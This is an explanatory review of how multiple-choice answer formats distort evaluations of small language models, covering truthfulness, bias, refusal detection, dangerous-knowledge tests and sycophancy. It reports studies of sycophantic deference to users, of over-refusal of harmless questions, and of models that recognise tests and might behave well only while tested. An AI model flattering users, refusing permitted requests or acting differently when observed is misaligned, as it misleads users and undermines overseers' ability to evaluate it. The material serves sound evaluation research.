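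A more direct test is to train a model with a reward for the format and none for correctness, so that any improvement can't come from learning which answers are right. Lyu cites a 2025 experiment by Shao and colleagues in which rewarding any boxed expression produced about half the gain on MATH-500 that rewarding correct answers did. In another study that Lyu cites, Wang and colleagues trained with a single example and found that a format reward recovered most of the gain.

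Other results show smaller effects. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) compares a format reward with a method that rewards a model for confidence in its answers. For one model, the format reward raised four of five scores by no more than 1.3 points and the fifth from 17.9% to 24.0%. The confidence method generally did better, though in some cases it did not. The gain from a format reward presumably depends on how often the model used the wrong format before.

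How much reinforcement learning helps also depends on the model's earlier training. Most of these experiments used Qwen models, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) warns that they may not represent base models in general, because their original training included so much synthetic data that they already follow instructions. Liu and colleagues repeated their training with Llama-3.2-3B, a base model without that preparation, and it barely improved. When they first trained the same model further on mathematical text, reinforcement learning brought much larger gains. The original Llama model had also practised the format and received rewards for correct answers, but it had learned too little mathematics beforehand to benefit much.

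## Safety tests of small models

Safety tests use the same formats as tests of knowledge, but a low score can be good or bad news. A small model that can't tie its answers to letters looks harmless on a test of dangerous knowledge, but unreliable on a test of truthfulness. The direction of the error therefore depends on the test:

| Test | Format failure | How the model looks |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge | The model knows the answer but gives the wrong letter | Safer than it is |
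| Truthfulness | The same | Less truthful than it is |
| Truthfulness, with the true answer always first | The model prefers the first option | More truthful than it is |
| Social bias | The model chooses by position, whoever is named there | Less biased than it is |
| Refusal of harmful requests | The program overlooks a refusal | Less safe than it is |
| Agreement with a user's opinion | The model chooses a letter regardless of the opinion | Less eager to please than it is |

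Much of the direct evidence on small models comes from Abbas and colleagues, who tested eight instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on the same questions under several scoring rules. They then repeated the tests with the models compressed from 16 bits per parameter to 8 and to 4.

### Truthfulness and the order of the options

HaluEval tests whether a model can tell a correct answer from a plausible invention. Each item gives some background, a question and two answers, so the chance level is 50%. The released version always lists the correct answer first. Abbas and colleagues scored 2,000 items with letters in that order, with letters in the reverse order, and with cloze scoring:

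| Model | Correct answer first | Correct answer second | Average of the two | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 97.5% | 0.5% | 49.0% | 47.6% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 18.8% | 80.2% | 49.5% | 54.5% |

SmolLM2-135M almost always chooses the first option, so an evaluator who used only the released order would wrongly conclude that it almost never falls for an invented answer. Its two scores in the letter format average 49% and its cloze score is no better, so no format shows any knowledge. TinyLlama-1.1B tends to choose the second option and scores far below chance in the released order. Its cloze score is a little above chance, which could reflect slight knowledge or the wording of the answers.

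The single-answer version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, also lists the correct answer first, so a preference for A looks like truthfulness unless the evaluator shuffles the options. Most of the eight models are less sensitive to option order than SmolLM2-135M, but order still strongly affects their answers. Averaged over models and datasets, reversing the options left the chosen answer unchanged in only 45% of cases.

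### When the right answer is "unknown"

BBQ tests for social bias with short stories about two people from different groups. In an invented example, a young man and an old man are waiting at a bank, and the model is asked which one had trouble with the cash machine. The story doesn't include that information, so the correct answer is the third option, "unknown". A model that keeps naming the old man is relying on a stereotype. Other BBQ items add the missing information, so the correct answer is one of the two people.

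On the ambiguous items, Llama-3.2-1B answered "unknown" 0.6% of the time with cloze scoring and 47.8% with letters. Both figures are hard to interpret. Cloze scoring may put answers like "cannot be determined" at a disadvantage, much as it does "none of the above", because they are unusual ways to continue a text that asks for a person. Letters remove that disadvantage but introduce a preference for certain answer positions. Random guessing would produce "unknown" a third of the time, so much of the 47.8% could come from chance or that preference.

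A model that rarely answers "unknown" isn't necessarily biased, because it may choose the young man as often as the old one. Choosing by position can conceal a bias for the same reason. If each group appears in each position equally often, a model that always answers A chooses both groups equally often, and a count of stereotyped answers shows no bias.

Answer format also affects larger models, though not always in the same direction. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested five leading models on lettered questions and open-ended versions of the same items. Without the lettered options, scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, were 4.8 points better on average, and one model rose from about 90% to 99%. The models therefore looked somewhat more biased on the lettered version, but the gap can't be attributed to the answer format alone, because a program extracted the letters while another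 language model judged the open-ended responses.

### Did compression make the model worse?

After compressing a small model, developers can use safety tests to check whether this did any harm. One might expect a flaw in the format to cancel out, because both versions of the model answer the same questions. Often it doesn't. Abbas and colleagues measured how compressing SmolLM2-1.7B to 4 bits changed its accuracy on HaluEval:

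| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cloze, per token | +9.8 points |
| Cloze, no normalisation | +0.8 points |
| Letters, correct answer first | −13.6 points |
| Letters, averaged over both orders | −7.3 points |

All of these except the +0.8 are statistically significant. So a careful study could report that compression made the model either better or much worse at rejecting false answers. The first two rules differ only in normalisation. With per-token scoring, compression to 4 bits significantly changed the HaluEval scores of six of the eight models, but none of the six changes remained significant under both other cloze rules.

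To see whether this was an isolated case, Abbas and colleagues collected 64 such changes across eight models, two levels of compression and four sets of questions. The cloze and letter estimates of these changes had a rank correlation of 0.10, so one estimate barely helps predict the other.

Noise alone would keep the correlation below 1, because most of the changes are small. To find out how far below, the researchers split the questions into random halves and compared the changes measured on each half. These correlated at 0.70 for cloze scoring and 0.84 for letters. If both formats measured the same underlying change, the highest correlation one could expect between them is about

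√(0.70 × 0.84) ≈ 0.77

The observed 0.10 is far lower, so the two formats must be measuring partly different things.

One reason is that compression changes position preferences. When compressed to 4 bits, all eight models chose the first option significantly more or less often than before. The largest shift was for SmolLM2-360M on ARC-Easy, where the share of first-option answers rose by 59.5 points. On TruthfulQA, 10 of 32 tests with letter scoring showed a significant effect of compression, compared with none of 48 with cloze scoring. The correct answer was always listed first, so a shift towards or away from A is enough to produce such effects. Position is only part of the explanation, because the correlation with cloze scoring was still only 0.13 when Abbas and colleagues averaged over all cyclic orders of the options. They recommend using cloze scoring for small models and accepting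 an effect only when it appears under several normalisation rules.

When a model's preference for one answer changes, it can also look like a loss of calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. After compression to 4 bits, SmolLM2-135M answered "yes" to 19% of the BoolQ questions, down from 58%, and its calibration error rose by 15 points. Correcting for that shift brought the error to 3 points below its level before compression. The model could hardly tell true statements from false ones either before or after compression.

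The 8-bit results also have a problem unrelated to the prompt. Programs usually run several questions through a model together to save time. With 8-bit compression, regrouping the HaluEval questions changed between 0.8% and 6.4% of the answers. In two of the six models tested, regrouping changed more answers than compression did.

### Finding the refusals

Many safety tests send a model harmful requests and use a program to count the refusals. The simplest programs look for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

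Abbas and colleagues initially used a list of 30 phrases to detect refusals in the first 200 characters of each response to 520 harmful requests from a set called AdvBench. When they read the responses, they found that the search had missed refusals for two reasons. One family of models wrote "can’t" with a curly apostrophe, which a program treats as a different character from the straight one in the list's "can't". Other responses began with a long introduction and refused only after the 200th character.

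The corrected program treats both apostrophes alike and searches the whole response. Two people then labelled 90 of the responses by hand, which allowed a comparison with WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to recognize refusals and harmful answers:

| Detector | Share of real refusals found | Share of flagged responses that were refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original phrase list | 33.3% | 68.2% |
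| Corrected phrase list | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| WildGuard | 95.2% | 83.3% |

The 33.3% is lower than the original list would score in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately added 20 responses with the two known mistakes to the sample. Without those, the list found 60.0% of the refusals. Over all AdvBench responses, it flagged 91% as many responses as the corrected version did.

Missed refusals make a model look more dangerous than it is, but a phrase list can also lead the program to count responses that aren't refusals. For example, the program would count a response beginning "I can't wait to help you with this" as a refusal because it contains "I can't". It also counts an empty response as a refusal, so a model that produces nothing looks perfectly safe.

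As with multiple-choice tests, these errors need not cancel out in a comparison. Let *r* be the true refusal rate, *f* the share of refusals that the detector finds, and *e* the share of other responses that it flags by mistake. Then

measured refusal rate = *f·r* + *e* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose a model refuses 60% of requests both before and after compression, and the detector makes no false alarms. If compression makes the model phrase its refusals less conventionally, so that the detector recognizes 70% of them instead of 80%, the measured refusal rate falls from 48% to 42%. The model appears less safe, although its safety has not changed.

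Something like this seems to have happened, but it explains only part of the measured effect. With 4-bit compression, the corrected phrase list detected 4.7 points fewer refusals across the eight models. Using the human labels, Abbas and colleagues estimated that about 2.6 of those points were now harmful answers, 1.0 point was harmless responses that weren't refusals, and 1.1 points were still refusals, which the detector had missed. So compression did make the models somewhat less safe, by roughly half as much as the phrase list suggests. The estimate depends on a small sample, and the two people who labeled it agreed only moderately before discussing their labels. It also assumes that the detectors' errors are equally common before and after compression, which the sample is too small to check.

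Detector errors of the size measured here can't explain the weakest models' low refusal rates. Before compression, the corrected list found refusals in 1.2% of TinyLlama-1.1B's responses and 4.8% of SmolLM2-135M's, compared with 98.3% for Llama-3.2-1B and 99.8% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. But counting every non-refusal as harmful overstates the danger. The researchers estimate that the eight models together failed to refuse 36% of the requests and gave harmful answers to 28%.

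A high refusal rate doesn't prove good judgement either, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on AdvBench. Abbas and colleagues also tested the models on 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the models refused 18.6% of them. Compressing Qwen2.5-0.5B to 4 bits raised its refusal rate on these questions by 22.4 percentage points.

Phrase lists can also distort results for leading models. Gringras found that scoring with a phrase list instead of a language-model judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five findings.

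### Is the dangerous knowledge really missing?

Letter scoring can hide dangerous knowledge, but the answer options can also help a model that lacks it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had to consider both possibilities. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with documents related to biological threats removed. They wanted to know whether the second group was truly ignorant of the subject.

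The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option questions. The questions aren't dangerous themselves but are meant to indicate knowledge in risky areas of biology. Models can score well above chance without reading the questions. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, nearly twice the chance level. Three larger models, with 32 billion parameters or more, scored between 50% and 55% when given only the options.

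O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions of the test. For the first, they removed the 405 questions that all three larger models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, they switched to cloze scoring, so that the model couldn't compare the options. This required removing 197 questions that make no sense without a list of options, which left 1,076.

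The first version lowered both models' scores but preserved most of the difference between them:

| Training text | All questions | The 405 removed questions | The 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Filtered | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The filtered model still scored 56.8% on the removed questions, so much of its apparent knowledge was skill at guessing from the options. The gap between the two models was also wider on those questions, at 16.5 points compared with 9.3 on the rest. Guessing from the options is evidently easier for a model that knows some biology, so removing those questions probably discards some evidence of real knowledge too.

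The 33.9% score on the remaining questions is still clearly above the 25% expected from guessing, but with cloze scoring the filtered models were at chance. They may have partial knowledge that helps only when they can compare the options. Shortcuts may also still give away some answers in the shorter test, because a question stayed in if even one of the three larger models failed to guess it.

The filtered model's low score could also have been a format failure, because removing biology documents might have removed multiple-choice questions and left the model with less practice at them. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained both models further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents that excluded the sensitive biology. The unfiltered model gained 2.1 points on the 868 questions and the filtered model gained 2.0, so the gap barely changed. The extra practice probably did so little because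 the earlier training text already included a large collection of instructions and questions.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The filtered models did well on a different set of lettered questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer. This shows that they could use the format and follow the subject, but lacked the knowledge to answer without the passage.

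A model can also score low because it has been trained not to use knowledge it has. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal states on harmful topics. The circuit-broken models scored even lower than the filtered ones on the 868 lettered questions. But their scores recovered quickly after some further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models' scores did not. Changing the answer format alone would not have revealed this difference.

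These models are more than twice the size of a small model, and they had been trained on multiple-choice questions. A base model with 1 billion parameters often has neither advantage, so a score of 25% on WMDP-Bio when answering by letter would not show that it lacks knowledge of the subject.

### Do base models agree with the user?

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published a test in which users introduce themselves, state an opinion and ask the model about it. In one item, a researcher called Alice says that work in her field is going well. The model must then answer "(A) Agree" or "(B) Disagree" to the claim that the field is on the wrong track. The sycophantic answer is B, because it matches Alice's opinion.

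Perez and colleagues found that large base models strongly favoured the user's view, and that this tendency increased with model size. Training on human preferences made little difference. This was surprising because a base model has no obvious reason to predict a flattering answer. The researchers suggested that models learn to do this from online discussions between like-minded people.

The blogger nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's models in *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size* and got a different result. The base model davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, gave the answer that agreed with the user an average probability of 53.7%, where 50% is neutral. A newer base model, davinci-002, gave it 53.5%. Model size made no difference. Only some of the models that OpenAI had trained further were clearly sycophantic.

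Readers of the post proposed two format-related explanations for the disagreement. Perez and colleagues had counted how often the agreeing answer was the more probable one, whereas nostalgebraist had averaged its probability. Switching to counting gave very similar results. Anthropic's prompt also ended with the words "I believe the best answer is" before the letter. Adding them raised davinci's score to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002's to 52.6%. Neither change comes close to explaining the disagreement.

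Symbol binding is a third possibility. The user never mentions a letter, so the model has to work out which option matches the opinion and then find its letter. A model that can't do this will score about 50% however much it wants to agree, as long as the agreeing answer is A and B equally often. The toy model of letter scoring gives

measured agreement − 50% = *s* × (true agreement − 50%)

where *s* is again the probability of successful binding. This could even produce the trend that Perez and colleagues saw. If larger models bind better, measured agreement rises with size although the true tendency stays the same. Nobody seems to have tested this.

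Trouble with answer letters explains at most part of the low scores of OpenAI's models. GPT-3's letter and cloze scores on OpenBookQA, in the tests by Robinson and colleagues, imply an *s* of about 0.5. With that *s* and a true agreement of 72%, GPT-3 would have scored about 61% on the opinion test, but it scored 54%. Its binding was probably weaker on the opinion test, where it had no worked examples, than on OpenBookQA, where it had five. But Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, also ran the opinion test on the base version of GPT-4, which scored only 56.7%, and trouble with letters is unlikely to explain that score in so capable a model.

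The figure of 72% comes from a more recent study that avoids letters. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, let models write their answers to questions from the same collection and had another language model judge which side they took. They tested three families of open models at each stage of training:

| Model | Base model | After training on example responses | Final model |
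|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 93.5% |

These base models, including the one small model, do tend to agree with the user. The two studies have no model in common, so they can't show whether answering by letter hid the same tendency in OpenAI's base models. Yang and colleagues also covered politics, philosophy and language research, and left out responses that took no clear side. Settling this would require testing the same base models in both formats. For now, differences in training text are at least as plausible an explanation for the different results as format.

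Base models' free-form answers can also be hard to score. In another test by Yang and colleagues, which measures flattery in personal advice, some base models gave incoherent responses. An incoherent response is unlikely to flatter anyone, so counting it could make a model seem less prone to flattery than it is. The researchers therefore reported the base models' results for coherent responses only.

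### Giving in about facts

Other tests check whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. Answer letters can cause the opposite error in these tests, because the suggestion often names the letter. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) put sentences such as "I think the answer is B" before a question and measured how much each one raised the score for B. They also included "One of the listed options is B," which mentions the letter without recommending it.

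Even this sentence made B more likely in all 13 model versions tested. Its effect was between half and all of the effect of saying that a professor had chosen B. Much of what looks like deference therefore comes from having recently read the letter, so even a small model that can't connect letters with answers could appear to follow the user's advice.

Whether the answer changes also depends on how strongly the model preferred its own answer. If *lead* is the difference in log-probability between the model's answer and the suggested one, the suggestion wins only if

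effect of the suggestion ≥ *lead*

A model with poor binding scores its top answer only slightly above the others. Even if it gives the user's opinion little weight, that can be enough to change its answer and make it look sycophantic.

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans measured the lead and the push separately in 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters (*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2026). They tested each model only on facts it had stated correctly at least once in 20 free responses, and averaged over both orders of two lettered options. Susceptibility depended mainly on model size. Instruction tuning usually made large models more resistant, but could make small ones less resistant.

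Small leads caused by the format might explain part of this, but probably not most of it. When the prompt only said who the user was, or offered a reward without favouring an answer, fewer than 1% of the answers changed. If the leads had been noise, these prompts would have changed many more. De Marez and colleagues had no condition that mentioned an answer without endorsing it, so their results can't separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of mentioning an answer.

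Base models can seem to hold their position in a conversation when they are only repeating themselves. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) describes debates in which a user keeps disagreeing with the model. Base models tended to repeat the same text from the second turn to the fifth, so the study did not report how long they held their position. Yao and colleagues had to leave out one base model, OLMo-2-7B, because it stopped answering with a letter after the user's reply. The three other base models mostly kept their answers when the user objected without a reason, while the further-trained versions gave in more often. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) likewise found that base models generally give in much less to misleading hints.

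Few studies have deliberately varied the format of a sycophancy test on small models. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) did, although only one of its three models, Qwen2.5-3B, is small. The researchers moved the instruction about how to write the answer from the user's objection to the original question. On the same 36 items, Qwen2.5-3B then gave in 19.0 points more often, and the slightly larger Qwen3-4B gave in 7.8 points less often.

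The position of a purely technical instruction can determine which of two models looks more sycophantic. The sample is small, and the wording of the instruction also changed slightly when it moved. In a second experiment with written answers and identical wording, moving the instruction lowered the rate by 5.1 points in Llama-3.1-8B and made no difference in Qwen3-4B. Gupta and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-3B followed the user 45.7 points more often when the objection named an answer. Part of that increase may come from mentioning the answer alone, which fits Yao and colleagues' results.

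Format also affects leading models. In Gringras's comparison, they scored 19.6 points better on sycophancy when they answered open-ended questions than when they answered with letters. But that result doesn't show which format measures a small model more accurately.

### Recognizing a test

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is taking a test or helping a real user. Safety researchers measure it because a model that recognizes tests could behave well only when it is being tested. The format of a question can reveal that it is part of a test, since a question with four lettered options almost certainly is. A model can learn this pattern without understanding anything about its own situation.

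In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), compact models read prompts, decided whether each came from a test or from real use, and explained why. One set of prompts mixed school mathematics problems from GSM8K with real conversations from WildChat, which differ in style as well as purpose. A 70-billion-parameter model sorted the explanations by the clue they mentioned, such as the task's formatting or having seen the question before. As the title indicates, smaller models relied more on format and larger ones more on context.

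A model's stated reasons may not be what determined its answer, so changing the format directly is a stronger test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) does this with prompts from tests and from real use, each written in both a benchmark and a casual style. If a model recognizes the situation, its answer should stay the same when only the style changes. A model that reacts to the style will instead classify a casually worded test as real use and a formally worded request as a test. Such a model looks more aware of its situation than it is, but only when the tests are written in a benchmark style.

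## Telling missing knowledge from a format failure

Suppose a small model scores 29.5% with letters on a test of 1,000 four-option questions. Under the toy model of letter scoring, that score is possible whether the small model favours the correct answer 70% of the time or hardly more often than by chance. An evaluator can narrow this down by changing one thing at a time and retesting. The table lists seven checks, roughly in order of increasing effort, and the conclusion each result supports.

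| Check | High or improved score | Low or unchanged score |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to cloze scoring | Letters hid something, either knowledge or the likelier wording of the correct answers. | The knowledge may be missing, or the wording may hide it. |
| Average over several orders of the options | A position preference was outweighing real evidence. | The letters carry little evidence. The cause may be binding or knowledge. |
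| Run a control task in the same format | The model can use the format on easy questions, so the real questions are probably the problem. | The model's letter scores are uninformative. It may or may not have the knowledge. |
| Switch to hybrid scoring | The letters were an obstacle. | If cloze scoring does better, the list is an obstacle. If all scores are low, missing knowledge becomes more likely. |
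| Add worked examples | The bare prompt did not make the task clear. | An unclear task is probably not the main problem. |
| Train briefly on the format, with unrelated content | The model probably had the knowledge already. | If the model now passes the control task, it probably lacks the knowledge. |
| Fit a probe to the internal states | The states contain the answer, though the model may not use it. | The states lack the answer, or contain it in a form that the probe can't read. |

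The conclusions in the last column are weaker because a model can fail for several reasons at once. The middle column can mislead too, since a score can rise through luck, clues in the options or newly learned facts.

### Changing the scoring rule and the order

A change of format can overturn a finding that seemed well supported. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) first found that fine-tuning (further training) lowered its model's score on common-sense questions by 3.0 points, with a drop in all 12 fine-tuned versions. A prompt that allowed only a letter as the answer turned the drop into a gain of 1.7 points on the same 300 questions, so the paper withdrew the claim.

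On 300 questions, 3.0 points is nine questions and 1.7 points is five, so neither difference is large. The agreement among the 12 versions was weaker support than it looked, because all 12 had answered in the same format. The letter-only prompt wasn't better in general, since it lowered the original model's score on logic questions to 29.6%, below the chance level of 33%.

An evaluator learns little from reordering the options once. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024), shuffling the answers lowered every model's accuracy by different amounts, so a drop does not identify which models have trouble with the format. Comparing one order with the average over several is more useful. Averaging may recover many points or practically none, as with the two compressed versions of Qwen3-0.6B.

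### Estimating binding with a control task

A control task gives an estimate of *s*, the probability of successful binding. Its answer should come from the prompt, not from memory. Many models can answer that corn is yellow without reading it in the prompt, so Wong and colleagues replaced the object names in the colour-copying task with "this object".

If the model can always find the correct answer, *k* is 1, and the formula for letter scoring becomes

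*c* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*

where *c* is the accuracy on the control task. Solving for *s* gives

*s* = (*c* − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)

Suppose the model from the beginning of this section scores 32.5% on a control task with four options. Then *s* = 0.075/0.75 = 0.1. Its 29.5% on the real test is 4.5 points above chance, so *k* = 0.25 + 0.045/0.1 = 0.70. This would be the model in the first row of the table in the first section.

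Unfortunately, dividing by 0.1 also multiplies the noise by ten. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the test score is about 0.014, so the standard error of *k* is about 0.14. A 95% interval runs from roughly 42% to 98%. The estimate is much more precise for models that bind well. The next table assumes 1,000 questions, a true *k* of 70% and an exactly known *s*:

| Binding (*s*) | Letter score | Standard error of *k* |
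|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29.5% | 14 points |
| 0.3 | 38.5% | 5 points |
| 0.5 | 47.5% | 3 points |
| 0.9 | 65.5% | 2 points |

To reach a standard error of 2 points with *s* at 0.1, the evaluator would need about 52,000 questions.

In practice, *s* has its own error. If the control task also has 1,000 questions, the standard error of *s* is about 0.02, and the standard error of *k* grows from 0.14 to about 0.17. The colour task has only 105 questions, or 420 prompts if each question is asked with the correct answer in each of the four positions. Even if all 420 count as independent, *s* could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.16. At 0.04, *k* would be well over 100%, which is impossible, and at 0.16 it would be 53%.

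A second problem, which more questions would not fix, is that the calculation assumes binding works as well on hard questions as on trivial ones. That assumption may be wrong. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the finished OLMo 7B binds colours to letters almost perfectly, but on datasets where it does less well, its scores for the letters are closer together, even when it answers correctly. The smaller gaps may reflect less certainty about the answer, but they also make it easier for a preference for a particular letter to change the model's choice, which the formula would count as a binding failure.

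If binding is harder on the real test than on the control task, the estimate of *k* comes out too low. Suppose *s* is 0.6 on the control task but only 0.3 on the test, and the model favours the correct answer 70% of the time. It scores 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7/4 = 38.5%. An evaluator who uses 0.6 gets *k* = 0.25 + 0.135/0.6, or 47.5%, and mistakes some of the binding failure for missing knowledge. A near-perfect score on the colour task is therefore good evidence that the model can use the lettered format, but the letters may still lower its score on a harder test.

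When a model's *s* is near 0.1, it makes sense to stop using letters, because no correction of the letter score will be precise enough to be useful.

### Trying the list without letters, and adding examples

Hybrid scoring keeps the list of options in the prompt but doesn't require the model to match answers to letters. Comparing it with letter and cloze scoring shows which part of the prompt causes trouble. If a model scores 26% with letters, 45% with hybrid scoring and 46% with cloze scoring, the letters are probably the obstacle. If the hybrid score were also 26%, the list itself would seem to be the obstacle.

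A hybrid score above the cloze score is harder to interpret. The model may have gained from comparing the options, or the list may have shown it which wording to use for an answer it already favoured. Neither explanation means that the model lacked the knowledge when it was tested with cloze scoring.

Worked examples help mostly when the task is unclear. A single example raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score on the lettered version of HellaSwag by 55 points, and it can't have taught the model that much common sense. Qian and colleagues also found that prompts with five examples gave more informative scores at every model size they tested. But examples can also lower scores, as they did when Llama-3.2-1B answered by letter, so a model that scores low with examples should be tested again without them.

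Examples can also change a model's output without changing its letter score. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned OLMo 7B with three examples and with none. Overall accuracy was similar, but the model put nearly all its probability on the chosen letter only when given examples. An evaluator who lets the model write freely would notice the difference, because without examples the model is more likely to begin with some other word.

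### Luck, and clues in the options

Reporting the highest score from several checks favours lucky results. If a model guesses on 1,000 four-option questions, the better of two independent attempts averages 25.8% and the best of ten about 27.1%. On a test of only 100 questions, the best of ten averages almost 32%. The evaluator can avoid this bias by using half of the questions to choose the format and reporting the score on the other half.

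The inflation is much greater if the evaluator chooses the better format for each question. A guesser who gets credit if either of two formats gives the right answer scores 1 − 0.75², or about 44%.

Random guessing inflates an otherwise useful measure for telling missing knowledge from a format failure. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings per format. They count a question as solved in a format if the model gets at least two of the three wordings right, and compare the share of questions solved in all four formats with the share solved in at least one. The second share is supposed to show what the model can answer in some form. But a model that knows nothing and guesses at random would solve half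 of the true/false versions and about 16% of the four-option ones, so it would be counted as solving about 58% of the questions in at least one format.

Clues in the answer options can also earn a model undeserved points. Nishant Balepur and colleagues studied these clues in *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), whose title names two ways of answering without seeing the question. The model may use an artifact in the options, such as a correct answer that is longer than the rest, or it may work out from the options what the question probably was.

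According to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), researchers have scored up to 70% on HellaSwag without the question. On MMMU Pro, an image-based test with ten options per question, the paper's own experiment reached 51% without the image or the question, compared with 10% for guessing.

If a model scores 25% with cloze scoring and 40% with letters, the extra 15 points may reflect knowledge that cloze scoring hid or clues that appear only in the lettered prompt. The evaluator can test this by giving the same model the lettered options without the question. Using the same model matters because models differ in how well they exploit clues. The GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters scored only 31.1% on HellaSwag when Holtzman and colleagues left out the question.

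*Answer Matching* points out that a high score without the question doesn't prove that the model relies on clues in the options when it can read the question. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed test questions, shows why evaluators shouldn't delete every question that a model can answer from the options alone. Models score much higher on such questions, perhaps partly because a model that knows the subject can answer correctly with or without the question. When the toolkit also accounts for how models succeed without the question, their accuracy on the flagged questions tends to be slightly lower than on the others.

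### Training on the format

Short training on the format is a far more sensitive check than the calculation with *s* and *k*. Suppose the training raises *s* from 0.1 to 0.9 and teaches the model no facts. The score of a model with a *k* of 70% would then rise from 29.5% to 65.5%, while a model that started at 29.5% because it knows little would hardly improve. Even 100 test questions could be enough to distinguish the two.

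It is hard to teach a model the answer format without also teaching it content. Ideally, the training questions would be about colours or invented words, and the evaluator would measure the cloze score before and after training. If the letter score rises and the cloze score stays the same, the model has probably learned to answer with letters. If both rise, it may have learned some of the content too.

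Published training runs on small models come close to this design. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had trouble with lettered multiple-choice questions. To fix this, its developers had a larger model write about 380,000 multiple-choice questions based on web documents that Gamayun had already seen in training. The labels varied between letters and numbers, upper and lower case, and different punctuation. Some answers were the label alone, and others included the answer text.

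The developers also compared the MMLU letter scores of several small models before and after instruction tuning, with five worked examples:

| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 23.0% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 31.2% | 45.6% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Gamayun 1.5B | 43.9% | 46.4% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 50.1% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 59.7% |

Only the two models that started near chance gained much from instruction tuning. If the tuning had mainly taught facts, the other models should have gained too, so most of the 14 to 17 points probably came from fixing the format failure. This evidence is indirect because instruction tuning varies between developers, and none of them limited it to the answer format.

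The stage with the 380,000 questions added only 2.5 points to Gamayun's score. Most of the improvement over an earlier version, which scored 29.0%, came when the developers added instructions to the original training text. The late part of that training also included more mathematics and general knowledge, so the 14.9 points gained there can't all be attributed to learning the format. Taking the lettered questions from familiar documents doesn't fully separate knowledge from format either. Such questions are unlikely to teach a model new facts, but practice may help it recall facts it already learned.

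Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model that tended to give correct answers in prose and leave out the letter. To fix this, they added examples in which the model only had to name the label of an option given in the prompt. These examples teach binding, or matching an option to its label, with almost no subject content. But they also trained the model on MMLU's own training set, so its final score doesn't show how much these examples contributed.

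Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues provide the best evidence that practice transfers. Practice on questions from other benchmarks also erased the newer models' lead on the lettered version of HellaSwag, and the remaining 0.9-point difference was not significant. HellaSwag questions are about how everyday scenes continue, so facts learned from other benchmarks could hardly explain this result.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) criticises this kind of practice because the result depends on the training data. The same base model can get quite different scores after training on different sets of reasoning problems. The paper also objects that MMLU's training data, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used, is mostly reading comprehension, while the test is about general knowledge. That mismatch may be a drawback for ranking models fairly, but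 it helps in diagnosing a format failure, because reading passages teach a model how to answer lettered questions while teaching it few of the facts in the test.

A low score after practice with the answer format is evidence of missing knowledge only if the model can now use the format. O'Brien and colleagues' biology-filtered models could, since they answered lettered questions when a passage supplied the facts. If a small model still fails this control task after training, its low test score could reflect either missing knowledge or trouble with the format.

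### Looking for the answer inside the model

When tests of the model's outputs all fail, an evaluator with access to its internal states can train a probe on them. The probe may show that those states encode which option is correct, but that the model fails to link that option to its letter. This is the most direct evidence of a binding failure, but it is easy to get a false positive.

The probe might learn the subject itself, because it has thousands of adjustable weights and the evaluator fits them with the correct answers. Wong and colleagues partly guarded against this by keeping all four options of a question on the same side of the split between fitting and testing, so that the probe couldn't benefit from having seen other options of a test question. Their science probe also succeeded on the colour questions, which is stronger evidence that it hadn't just learned the subject, since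 no fact about science would help there.

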